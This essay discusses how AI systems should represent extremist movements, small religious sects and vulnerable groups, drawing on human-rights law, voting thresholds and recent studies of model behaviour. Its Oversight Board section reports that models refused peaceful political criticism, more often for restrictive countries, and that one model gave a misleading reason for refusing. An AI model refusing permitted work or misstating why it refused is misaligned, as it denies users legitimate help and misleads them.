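The harm an output can do depends on how it reflects a view, so each level of reflection needs its own threshold. Suppose the group of 30 is a movement that wants its neighbours expelled.

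The threshold should be lowest for describing the movement. If 30 of 1,000 public comments call for expulsion, a summary that omits them misleads the council that commissioned it. The neighbours they want expelled have more reason than anyone to want the council to know. Here, the harm the movement might do is a reason to mention it even though it is below the quota. The summary should state the demand plainly and leave out details, such as addresses, that would help someone find those neighbours.

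A reader may also need to know why people join the movement, for example because rents have doubled and it blames newcomers. An explanation should give the reasons accurately enough for members to recognise them, because a caricature leaves readers unprepared for the arguments they will hear. It should also attribute those reasons to the movement, check the factual claims, and describe what expulsion would do to the people expelled. Whether to include the explanation depends on its relevance to the question, not on how many members the movement has.

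The threshold is much higher when the system itself argues for the view. If a chatbot gave one-sided answers in proportion to each view's public support, it would argue for expulsion in 3 of every 100 replies to open questions. If the movement grew to 270 members, that would rise to 27. That growth would make the unrequested advocacy more dangerous but no easier to justify.

Requests are different, because a student preparing to debate the movement may need to see its best case. A developer could let an AI provide that but have it refuse to write leaflets telling the neighbours to leave. The number of readers matters too. If one reader in 100,000 would attack someone after reading a persuasive text, 1,000 readers would probably produce no attacks, while 10 million would produce about 100. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely varies between texts, so signs a developer can check, such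 as a named target or a call to act immediately, are a more practical basis for refusing.

An extremist view should not be built into a default, however many people support it. Suppose 520 people wanted a housing assistant to hide available flats from 50 of their neighbours. With only one default to set, the Droop quota would give the 520 a claim to it. But hiding the flats would deny the 50, because of who they are, a service that everyone else receives. It would be wrong even with 950 supporters, and in many countries it would also be illegal discrimination.

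### Who decides what is extremist

The German procedure for banning a party separates the accuser from the judge. Tageblatt explains that only the federal government or one of the two legislative chambers can apply for a ban, and the Constitutional Court decides. An AI developer usually both writes its own definition of extremism and applies it. The groups it restricts may never learn of the decision, which would leave them unable to challenge it.

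Government supervision could check that power, but governments also have reasons to restrict their critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models reproduce governments' limits on speech. The Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook. In March 2026 it sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board repeated each request five times and analysed 13,524 responses.

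| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A text justifying violence, or a limerick depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

The models refused violent requests at almost the same rate everywhere, which is roughly what Mill's limit would require. Their refusal rates for peaceful criticism varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 0% and 30%, respectively. These differences were avoidable, since Grok 4 Fast refused no such requests and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% about permissive places and 24% about restrictive ones.

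Some models also gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it did not create protest material about any political leader. It refused all five requests for a flyer criticising China's president, but wrote all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

A refusal might protect a user in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime. But the Board sent its requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where Thai law does not apply. A safer and less restrictive response would be to write the flyer and warn that distributing it in Thailand could lead to prosecution. Concern about safety may also explain why the models, when they did give opinions, were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places. They often cited physical or legal danger and did not usually praise the governments.

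The study does not establish that speech laws caused the refusals. The Board compared only ten places, which differ in many other ways, and it could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate rules or something else. Speech laws alone do not easily explain Taiwan's refusal rate, which was the fifth highest despite its strong protection of speech. The Board tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so people using consumer apps may see different results.

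Training data could partly explain this. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, of how state-influenced text affects models. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that people generally don't consider China one. When they asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition of democracy. GPT-4o and Claude Opus both gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to Fortune (2026). The *Nature* researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots.

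These findings also undermine estimates of a group's size based on text. A government can publish the same position thousands of times while its critics stay silent to avoid prison. In the Associated Press report, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who studies AI and misinformation, suggests that developers not count thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Removing the copies would correct the overcounting of the government's position, but it would not reveal how many people would criticise the government if it were safe.

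The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive and explain how they responded. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a proposed U.S. Federal Trade Commission policy on a different danger, companies secretly training models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert considers that danger speculative but thinks the Board found a real problem. A policy aimed at deliberate distortion would not cover a model that had absorbed a government's limits on speech without anyone at the company intending it.

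## Small sects: rights that do not depend on numbers

For some claims, the threshold is one person. A clerk who mocks a visitor's religion wrongs that visitor, whether a billion other people share the religion or nobody else does. On the rights-based position, individuals hold such claims, so the members of a sect of 30 have them regardless of the sect's size. Unlike the five employees with violent former partners, they don't have to prove severe harm.

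### A minority right with no minimum size

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities. States may not deny them the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language with others in their group. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 23* (1994), the official guidance on the article, describes this as a right of individuals, in addition to the rights they share with everyone else.

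Neither text sets a minimum size. The Committee wants objective criteria for whether a minority exists, so that a government can't abolish one by refusing to recognise it. It also accepts that the right is of little use if the group can't maintain its religion, and that states may have to protect minorities from private parties as well as officials.

The reference population still matters. In *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), English-speaking business owners in Quebec complained about a law that required French-only outdoor signs. The Committee held that Article 27 didn't cover them, because English speakers are a minority in Quebec but a majority in Canada. (They won on freedom of expression instead.)

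### Beliefs that need no sect

Article 27 presupposes a group. American courts have protected believers whose group disagreed with them, and believers with no group at all.

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at an Indiana foundry after his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Indiana refused him unemployment benefits, and its supreme court gave weight to the fact that another Witness had no scruples about the same work. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Thomas by eight votes to one. It held that religious freedom covers beliefs that other members of a sect don't share. It protected Thomas's beliefs even though he was "struggling" with them and couldn't state them precisely. The Court said judges are not competent to decide which of two Witnesses has understood their faith correctly, but it left room to reject a claim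 "so bizarre, so clearly nonreligious in motivation" that it deserves no protection.

William Frazee, a Christian, turned down a temporary shop job because it required work on Sundays. Illinois denied him unemployment benefits because he belonged to no established sect or church and didn't cite the teaching of one. In *Frazee v. Illinois Department of Employment Security* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a sincere religious belief was enough. The claimants in its earlier cases had all belonged to sects, but the Court explained that none of those decisions depended on their membership.

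Thomas and Frazee each wanted an exemption for himself, and the right to such exemptions is limited. A year after *Frazee*, in *Employment Division v. Smith*, the Court held that the Constitution doesn't require religious exemptions from neutral laws that apply to everyone. It conceded that leaving exemptions to legislators would put less common religious practices at a disadvantage.

European judges ask more about the belief itself. The European Court of Human Rights' *Campbell and Cosans Case* (1982) concerned two Scottish mothers who objected to corporal punishment in their sons' schools. The judges had to decide whether their objection was a "philosophical conviction" that the state must respect in education. They required a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance, and found that the mothers' view had it. Cohesion here means that the ideas fit together, whereas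 under the quota rules a group's cohesion depends on how many people approve a statement.

The judges also required a conviction to be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity. A group of 30 people who want their neighbours expelled would fail this test, but a group of the same size who think it wrong to eat animals would have a good chance of protection, because in 2020 a British employment tribunal, using a test derived from this case, held that ethical veganism is a protected belief.

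The weakness of the European test is that somebody has to judge whether a belief is cogent, and a believer like Thomas, who couldn't put his scruple into words, might do badly. A chatbot seldom needs to make that judgment, because taking a user's word about their own belief places no burden on other users.

### What such rights could require of an AI system

These rules bind states, so they don't directly govern how a private company's chatbot should behave. But the interests they protect are much the same when the other party is a chatbot, and we can work out what respecting them would involve.

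The most basic requirement is to describe a group accurately, in terms its members would recognise. An accurate account also includes criticism of the group, with attribution, rather than just repeating the leadership's version. *I was pressured into refusing a blood transfusion aged 11* (Kalus, 2026), for example, reports former Jehovah's Witnesses' criticism of the movement's revised rules on blood, including the headline complaint that the revision changes nothing. For a sect of 30, most of the available text may come from a hostile newspaper story, or there may be no text at all. The accurate answer is then that the model has little information about the sect.

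A ban on ridicule is easier to follow. A model can report, without mocking the people who believed it, that a movement's prediction of the end of the world was wrong.

Members who ask for advice should also get advice that fits their own tradition. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular. Five models answered each dilemma, then answered again after the user pushed for a different reply. Two AI judges, one of which was also a model under test, scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). When the user's faith was unstated, the average score after the push was −0.03 for Roman Catholics and Sunni Muslims. One line saying that the user was a practising believer raised it to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised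 it to +0.71.

Models evidently have enough information to help these believers once told whom they are advising. The study is less useful for sects. All seven religious traditions in it are large, yet Protestants were still hard to score. An early version used one guide for six Protestant families, and the guided scores ranged from +0.79 for Lutherans to +0.32 for Methodists. Kadous and colleagues then wrote 50 questions, answered each from seven Protestant traditions, and kept only those on which all seven agreed. This fix is sensible, but it removes the points on which a small denomination differs from its neighbours.

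A deeper mismatch with the rights-based position is that Kadous and colleagues score advice against the tradition's texts rather than the user's own understanding of them, whereas Thomas won his case based on his own understanding. In one conversation, a Catholic asks about assisted dying for a father with cancer, gets advice that fits Church teaching, and then asks the model to set the faith aside. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra does so, and its score drops from +1 to −1, even though the user is entitled to set the faith aside if the right belongs to the person.

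The last requirement concerns defaults. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant fills in admission forms and enters "accepts blood products" unless the patient objects. A Jehovah's Witness who signs without noticing the entry has agreed on paper to something they consider a serious sin. The hospital can instead have the assistant ask every patient. Other patients still get the treatment they want, so the hospital has no competing interests to weigh and no need to count Witnesses. Rights give much less guidance when a default has to be the same for everybody.

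### No right to a place in every answer

Every sect can have these protections at the same time, because describing one fairly takes no space from another, and members who ask for help get it in their own conversations. Sects could not all have a right to appear in every general answer. The Center for the Study of Global Christianity counts more than 40,000 Christian denominations, many of them the same church in different countries. An answer about coping with grief that gave each one ten words would need more than 400,000 words for Christianity alone.

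The court cases don't support such a right either. Indiana had to pay Thomas his benefits, but it didn't have to tell other foundry workers about his objection to making weapons.

A small group can reasonably demand that its views face the same test of relevance as everyone else's. If an answer lists three religions that restrict a medical procedure and has room for a fourth with the same rule, the fourth's small size is a poor reason to leave it out.

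### Omission from a system with over a billion users

The opposing view is that a few chatbots now reach so many people that absence from their answers is a serious loss in itself. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five largest providers have more than 1.5 billion weekly users. Readers of a newspaper that ignored a sect could turn to a competitor, but when one model answers hundreds of millions of people, a religion that it never mentions may slowly drop out of public knowledge.

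Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, make a version of this case for religion in general. They draw on an argument from media research in the 1970s that absence from public communication amounts to erasure. They asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as how to forgive or whether to end an affair, and gave full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. They also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion in an answer. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives figures by topic:

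| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The true gap on everyday questions is probably smaller, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch. They also asked people about conversations between two ordinary people, not about chatbots. The results can't show that small groups are left out, since a model could get a perfect score by mentioning prayer every time and never naming a sect.

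Wingate and colleagues accept that every answer is finite and must omit something. They suggest, among other things, that the model ask whether the user would like guidance from a religious perspective. The question would be welcome in an answer about a funeral, though tiresome in one about tax. It is probably the best remedy for small groups too, because the same dozen words work whether the user belongs to a church of a billion or a sect of 30. Kadous and colleagues got an improvement from a single line, which suggests that the user's reply would help.

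It would not help outsiders discover the sect, so that part of the objection stands. A developer can reduce this loss by including small groups where they are relevant to the question, but not by including every group in every answer. The number of users is a stronger reason to describe sects accurately. If one in 100,000 of those 1.5 billion users asks about a sect of 300 people in a given week, 15,000 people get an answer, or 50 for every member. The sect has no realistic way to correct a mistake that reaches so many people.

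### Three questions about blood transfusion

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse transfusions of other people's blood on religious grounds. *What to Do When You Can't Transfuse* (Abib, Hensley and colleagues, 2026) puts their number at 9.2 million worldwide and over 1 million in the United States. The US figure is about 0.3% of residents, so under the Droop quota an answer would need more than 300 places before Witnesses could claim one. But the share of an answer they can claim ranges from none to almost all of it, depending on the question.

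| Question | Natural reference population | Witnesses' position in it | Place of their teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a transfusion safe? | Everyone who might need one | About 0.3% in the US | None |
| How should a hospital treat a patient who refuses? | Patients who refuse | The most common religious group | A main example |
| What do Witnesses believe about it? | Witnesses | Everyone | The subject |

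#### Whether a transfusion is safe

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they read certain biblical passages as forbidding them. This belief isn't a claim about medical risk, so it would have no bearing on whether transfusions are safe even if half the country held it.

Jehovah's Witnesses' medical experience is relevant. In the 1970s the surgeon Denton Cooley and colleagues described more than 500 heart operations on Witnesses without transfusion, and later trials on the general population found that doctors could safely transfuse less often than they used to. Abib and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 154,000 surgical patients with iron-deficiency anaemia. Within 30 days, 3.3% of those given intravenous iron had died, compared with 5.2% of those given red blood cells. The researchers matched the two groups, but the transfused patients may still have been sicker.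 A good answer can use these findings without mentioning the religion.

#### How a hospital should treat a patient who refuses

The people affected are now the patients who refuse blood, and Jehovah's Witnesses are prominent among them. Glover, Adkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconsidering blood refusal* that other patients worry about infection or about whether donors have had particular vaccines.

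An answer should explain that hospitals generally respect an adult's refusal if the adult is able to decide, but that US courts have long allowed transfusions for children over their parents' objections. It should also describe the alternatives, such as treating anaemia before surgery and taking smaller blood samples. Doctors can also collect, wash and return the blood a patient loses during an operation, which about 95% of Witnesses accept once someone explains it. Abib and colleagues report that patients at their own hospital, Johns Hopkins, did as well without transfusion as similar patients did with standard care. Refusing blood can still be fatal, and although there are no official figures, *Cultural competences among future nurses and midwives* cites estimates of up to 1,000 deaths a year in the United States.

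A patient's own wishes matter more than statistics about Jehovah's Witnesses. More than 90% accept some minor components of blood, such as albumin or clotting factors, but the rest may not. Glover and colleagues advise doctors to confirm a patient's current wishes directly and not infer them from past refusals. A hospital assistant that saw "Jehovah's Witness" in a record and ticked every refusal box would repeat Indiana's mistake with Thomas by treating the sect's position as the member's own.

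#### What Witnesses believe about it

Here the answer should state the Jehovah's Witnesses' teaching on blood. The movement adopted it in 1945, citing passages in Genesis, Leviticus and Acts. It forbids transfusions of donated red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma, and leaves the use of smaller components to each member's conscience. When Witnesses are the reference population, disagreements among them also become relevant, as do the objections of former members.

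The answer also has to be current. On 20 March 2026 the movement's Governing Body allowed members to decide whether to store their own blood before an operation and receive it back. AABB's *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026) confirms that the ban on donor blood remained at that point. A model trained only on older text would get the rule on stored blood wrong.

Later reports conflict. AJWRB (2026), a website critical of the blood policy, reports that on 18 September the Governing Body made donor red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets a matter of conscience too. Abib and colleagues, whose paper came out four days later, still describe donor blood as forbidden, and in late October Glover and colleagues mention only the March change. Medical papers take weeks to appear, so these two are weak evidence against the September report. A chatbot should present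 the March change as established, attribute the September change to AJWRB, and tell anyone facing an operation to check the current policy.

### How models portray small religions

Few researchers have measured this, and *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* is the most direct attempt. Israelsen and colleagues told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked each for its thoughts. The 182 questions covered every ordered pair of 14 religious and non-religious identities and produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28.

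Three of the 14 were minority religions: the Bahá'í Faith, the Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses. Nearly all the models discouraged joining the Witnesses and encouraged leaving. The odds that a model encouraged joining were 67% lower than for Catholicism, and the odds that it encouraged leaving were 58% higher. Small size doesn't explain this, because the models on average favoured the Bahá'í Faith, which probably has fewer members than the Witnesses. However, Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports that Grok and Anthropic's models were negative towards Bahá'ís.

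Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the pattern bias, because religions differ in how much commitment they require and how open they are to new members. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological harm that former members report. Both are relevant to someone about to join. But the warning is fair only if the model raises comparable facts about other religions, which an encouragement score doesn't measure.

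There is even less evidence on accuracy. CEFE-AI (2026), the university consortium also behind the study by Wingate and colleagues, tested models on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine and found that accuracy didn't steadily improve in newer models. The consortium includes Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saints' church, so it had the expertise to write the questions but also a stake in the results. Most small religions have no university to run such tests.

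In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models assigned religions to invented people. They mostly chose Christian or unaffiliated, and often gave Hindus, Jews and Muslims shares at or near zero. The results had no separate category for any smaller religion. Even the three minority religions that Israelsen and colleagues tested each have millions of members. None of these studies covered a sect of a few hundred people or a religion founded in recent decades.

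## Vulnerable groups: when a lower number should be enough

Some groups have more trouble being heard than their numbers suggest. Few of their members may rate AI answers, and others may be unable to read a survey's questions or afraid to say what they think. A uniform threshold can exclude groups because of these barriers. Some political theorists have therefore argued for special representation, and several countries have written lower thresholds into law.

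### The argument from disadvantage

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young made an influential case for special representation in *Polity and Group Difference* (1989). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some groups in a society have more power than others.
2. Public debate expects citizens to set aside their own group's experience and argue from a general point of view.
3. Privileged groups have had the most influence over what counts as general, so their outlook seems neutral and other groups' concerns seem like special interests.
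4. Treating all contributions alike therefore favours the privileged, and oppressed groups need guaranteed ways to be heard.

Kymlicka (1993) explains in *Group Representation in Canadian Politics* that Young's remedies included public money for advocacy groups, guaranteed seats in political bodies, and a group's right to veto policies that directly affect it.

The third step applies easily to AI, since a recipe assistant that suggests chicken to everyone seems neutral to people who eat chicken. The fourth is harder to defend, because a group can be disadvantaged even if guaranteed places are not the right remedy. Kymlicka compares such guarantees to affirmative action. Both raise doubts about whether they work, whether a less controversial measure would be enough, and whether they reach the right people.

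In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), the British political theorist Anne Phillips argued that excluded groups need some of their own members present when decisions are made. Anyone could speak for a group if everyone already knew what it needed, but excluded groups often have concerns that no party has taken up, and questions arise that no manifesto covered. People who share the group's experience are more likely to notice what is missing.

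Phillips's argument exposes a gap in the quota rules, which apply only to statements that somebody has already written. If a model drafts eight positions on a city's bus service from existing comments, the drafts may include nothing from wheelchair users who gave up on buses years ago. Someone has to ask these users for their views first, because a lower quota would not help them if they had no statement to approve.

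Neither argument requires mirror representation, the idea that every assembly should resemble the population. Kymlicka rejects it as a general theory, partly because its reasoning applies to ever smaller groups. If men cannot speak for women, it is unclear how white women could speak for women of colour, or able-bodied women for disabled women. Mirror representation can also give people outside a group an excuse to stop trying to speak for it. Critics say this happened in New Zealand, where non-Māori came to see the guaranteed Māori seats as relieving them of responsibility for Māori affairs.

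Kymlicka accepts guaranteed representation on two narrower grounds. One is that a barrier in the political process keeps a group from being heard, in which case the guarantee should end when the barrier does. The other is a people's right to govern itself, which Kymlicka regards as permanent and applies to Aboriginal peoples and the Québécois.

### Enough voices to be heard

If representatives don't have to mirror the population, there is little reason to insist on exact proportions. Kymlicka distinguishes a proportional share of representatives from a threshold number, which is enough to express a group's views effectively.

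The threshold number can be lower than the proportional share. Women made up over half of Canada's population in the early 1990s but only 13% of its federal MPs. A national women's organisation demanded half the seats in the Senate so that women would have a "place at the table", but Kymlicka points out that this need not require half the seats.

The threshold can be higher than the number of seats a small group would get based on its share of the population. Aboriginal people were 3.5% of the population, which is less than one seat on a committee of 20. Even with one or two seats, members of a marginalised group are likely to be ignored.

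In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued that a group needs representatives in proportion to its size for votes, but may in principle need only one person who can make the argument in a discussion. In practice, a disadvantaged group often needs more, partly so that its members can show where they disagree with one another.

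An AI answer is meant to inform readers, not to settle a vote, so a threshold number fits it better than a proportional share. If a developer includes the view of the 30, and stating it with its main reason takes 25 words, the developer should give it about 25 words, even though its proportional share of a 200-word answer would be six. This determines how much space an included group gets, but not how many people a group needs to be included.

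### Germany's exemption for national minorities

German law exempts parties of national minorities from the 5% threshold, which exists to keep parliament from fragmenting. The South Schleswig Voters' Association (SSW) represents the Danish and Frisian minorities in the far north. In the 2025 federal election it won one seat with about 76,000 votes, or 0.15%. The BSW, which was not exempt, fell below the threshold and won no seats despite receiving nearly 2.5 million votes.

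The SSW is exempt from the legal threshold, but it still has to win enough votes for a seat under the normal formula, roughly 34,000 in 2025. This implied threshold keeps the party's influence close to its share of the vote.

Germany's exemption from the 5% threshold hardly fragments parliament, because it covers only parties representing the country's four recognised national minorities: Danes, Frisians, Sorbs, and German Sinti and Roma. People of Turkish descent are far more numerous, but a party representing them would have to win 5% of the vote.

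### Five per cent or 10,000 people

In the United States, section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires some counties and other local areas to provide ballots and election information in languages besides English. According to the Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, an area has to do so for a language group if two conditions hold:

- More than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, belong to the group and have limited English.
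- The proportion of these citizens with less than a fifth-grade education is higher than the national rate.

Separate rules apply to American Indian reservations. The Justice Department's *About Language Minority Voting Rights* explains that the law covers only American Indians, Asian Americans, Alaskan Natives and citizens of Spanish heritage, the groups that Congress found had faced barriers to voting.

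The original formula used only the percentage. Congress added the absolute number in 1992, and since then a group has needed to meet only the lower of the two thresholds. The two thresholds are equal in a county with 200,000 voting-age citizens.

| Voting-age citizens in the county | 5% of them | Size a group must exceed | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
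| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5,000,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

A percentage threshold can exclude a large group in a populous place. Voters who can't read the ballot need a translation no matter how many English speakers live nearby, and translating a ballot costs about as much in a big county as in a small one. *Senate Expands Bilingual Ballot Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that Los Angeles County would have to add ballots in Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese and Tagalog under the expanded program, and that the number of counties nationwide with ballots in other languages was expected to rise from 197 to 256.

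The percentage still matters in small counties, where a group could be most of the electorate without reaching 10,000. Neither figure follows from a principle, and the Bush administration had preferred a minimum of 20,000. The minimum also applies to each county separately, so if 9,000 people with limited English live in each of two large neighbouring counties, neither county has to help them.

### Canada's sliding scale

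The German and American rules each have a cutoff, above which a group gets the whole benefit. Canada's constitution guarantees schooling in the minority official language where there are enough children, and Canadian courts let the benefit grow with the number of children.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Mahe v. Alberta* (1990). French-speaking parents in Edmonton, where 242 students attended a French school, wanted an independent school board. The judges placed them in the middle of a scale:

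| Number of children | What parents can claim |
|---|---|
| Enough for classes | Teaching in French |
| Enough for a school, as in Edmonton | A school, guaranteed seats on a shared board, and control over matters of language and culture |
| Enough for a school system | An independent board |

The Supreme Court of Canada places a group on the scale by considering which services make educational sense for that many students and what those services would cost. It counts the people who would eventually use the service, because a count of current students would miss families who had no French school to choose. In a 2020 case from British Columbia, the Court added that if the province runs schools of a similar size for the English-speaking majority, judges should presume that the number is large enough for a French school.

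AI developers could use both counting methods. A company that counts only current users of a screen-reader version will underestimate how many blind people would use a better version. If a chatbot gives a paragraph to other communities of 20,000 people, the developer needs a reason to give this one less space.

The compromise in Edmonton gave the parents full control over language and culture, but only a proportional say in the shared board's general business. Similarly, a Deaf association could make the final decision on how a chatbot describes its members' sign language, without extra influence over answers about tax.

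### Counting some people more than once

Weighted counting is one way to lower the bar in a quota system. Suppose the group of 60 faces a barrier that the others do not, and the developer counts each member twice. The group then counts as 120 in an enlarged total of 1,060. With eight places, the quotas become

Droop: 1,060/9 ≈ 117.8
Hare: 1,060/8 = 132.5

so the group passes the Droop quota but not the Hare quota. Under the Droop quota nobody loses a guaranteed place. The 520 can still claim four places, the 270 two and the 120 one, and the 60 get the place that was unclaimed.

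In general, let a group of g people in a population of n have weight w. Its weighted size, wg, has to exceed the new total, n + (w − 1)g, divided by k + 1. Solving for the weight gives

w > (n − g)/(kg)

for the Droop quota. For the Hare quota, the weight must be at least (n − g)/((k − 1)g). The group of 60 needs a weight of more than 1.96 under Droop and at least 2.24 under Hare. The group of 30 would need more than 4.04 or at least 4.62, respectively, so doubling would not help it.

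Giving one group extra weight also raises the quota for the others. If the developer doubles the 30 as well, the total rises to 1,090 and the Droop quota to about 121.1. The 30, who count as 60, still fall far short. The 60, who count as 120, now miss the quota too, as does the unweighted group of 120, which had a guaranteed place before anyone was counted twice.

A developer could avoid this by giving protected groups a lower quota and leaving the total alone. Half the original Droop quota is about 55.6 people, which the group of 60 would pass. But more groups could then qualify than the output has places for. Seven ordinary groups of 112 and three protected groups of 60 total 964 people, and all ten groups would qualify for only eight places. Weighted counting avoids this problem because it works exactly as if the extra people existed.

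### An absolute floor, oversampling and consultation

An absolute floor for AI would resemble section 203's threshold of 10,000 voters. The developer would not have to choose between a country's adults and the world's as the reference population, since a group of 60,000 would pass either way. But a floor this low cannot guarantee every qualifying group a place in every general answer, because six billion adults could form 600,000 separate groups of 10,000. It suits benefits that take no space from anyone else, such as supporting a group's language or testing whether answers about the group are accurate.

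Oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population, can measure the group's views more accurately or give them more weight, and developers should keep these two purposes separate. If 30 of 1,000 raters belong to a group and half of them hold a view, the estimate of how common that view is in the group has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 300 raters from the group, the margin falls to about 6. The developer can then scale their ratings back to 3% of the total, which keeps the more accurate estimate without giving the group extra influence. Without that step, the 300 would make up almost 24% of 1,270 raters, which has the same effect as counting each of the original 30 ten times.

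Who does the rating can change what a developer learns. Ali and colleagues found that Black participants rated the same set of AI answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. For their training experiments, they used equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. This shows what each group's feedback does to a model, though a developer who kept those equal numbers in a finished product would be giving the smaller group extra weight. (Training for the worst-off group goes further by ignoring size altogether.)

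Consultation gives a group more influence only on subjects that affect it. Before changing how a chatbot answers questions about blindness, a developer could ask blind people to review the answers, however small their share of users. The United Nations disability convention of 2006 similarly requires governments to consult disabled people, through their organisations, on decisions that concern them. Consultation is probably the best option for very small groups, because 20 people can point out an error that a survey of 1,000 would miss. But it is weaker than a quota, since the developer does not have to act on the advice.

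### Inclusion without accurate representation

Some developers and researchers have tried to save the cost of consulting a group by asking a model to speak as one of its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether this works in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They gave four models instructions such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America" for 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They also recruited 3,200 people. For each identity, some participants were members who answered as themselves, and others were outsiders who answered as they imagined a member would.

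Wang and colleagues then used six measures of similarity to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers. The table shows, for three of the identities, how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Identity | "What is it like to be…?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
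| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision and mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. Blind people have opinions on immigration that have nothing to do with eyesight. Wang and colleagues suggest that training text rarely identifies its author, so a phrase like "a blind person" mostly appears in text about blind people, much of it written by people who aren't blind. The result for White people fits this explanation, because White people rarely mention their own race.

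The models also made the groups seem more uniform than they are. On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from people. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, models kept describing others ignoring that person's pronouns, while human participants also wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary and about using more than one set of pronouns.

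Two simple remedies helped only partly. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved answers closer to what Black participants had written. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

The study has limits. For many identities, members and outsiders did not differ significantly, so a model's being closer to the outsiders may mean little for those identities. The models date from 2023, and the best current ones are far more capable. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, but they make no claim about other kinds of training. Ali and colleagues cite later evidence of flattening from a 2025 study, in which 21 models showed less variation in their preferences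 than 15,000 people in five countries.

A lower threshold can therefore get a group included in an answer without conveying its view. If a developer doubles the weight of the 60 and then has a model write their statement from a label, the added statement may express an outsider's idea of them. Writing the statement from the members' own words and asking them to rate it, as Fish and colleagues did on abortion, makes this less likely.

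### Who decides that a group is vulnerable

Giving disadvantaged groups extra weight helps them little if the definition of disadvantage covers most people. Young's list of oppressed groups included women, working-class people, old people, disabled people and several ethnic minorities, and Kymlicka estimates that it covered 80% of Americans. If a developer counted 800 of the 1,000 people twice, the total would be 1,800 and the Droop quota for eight places would be 200. The group of 60 would count as 120, still short of the quota, and its share of the total would rise only from 6% to 6.7%.

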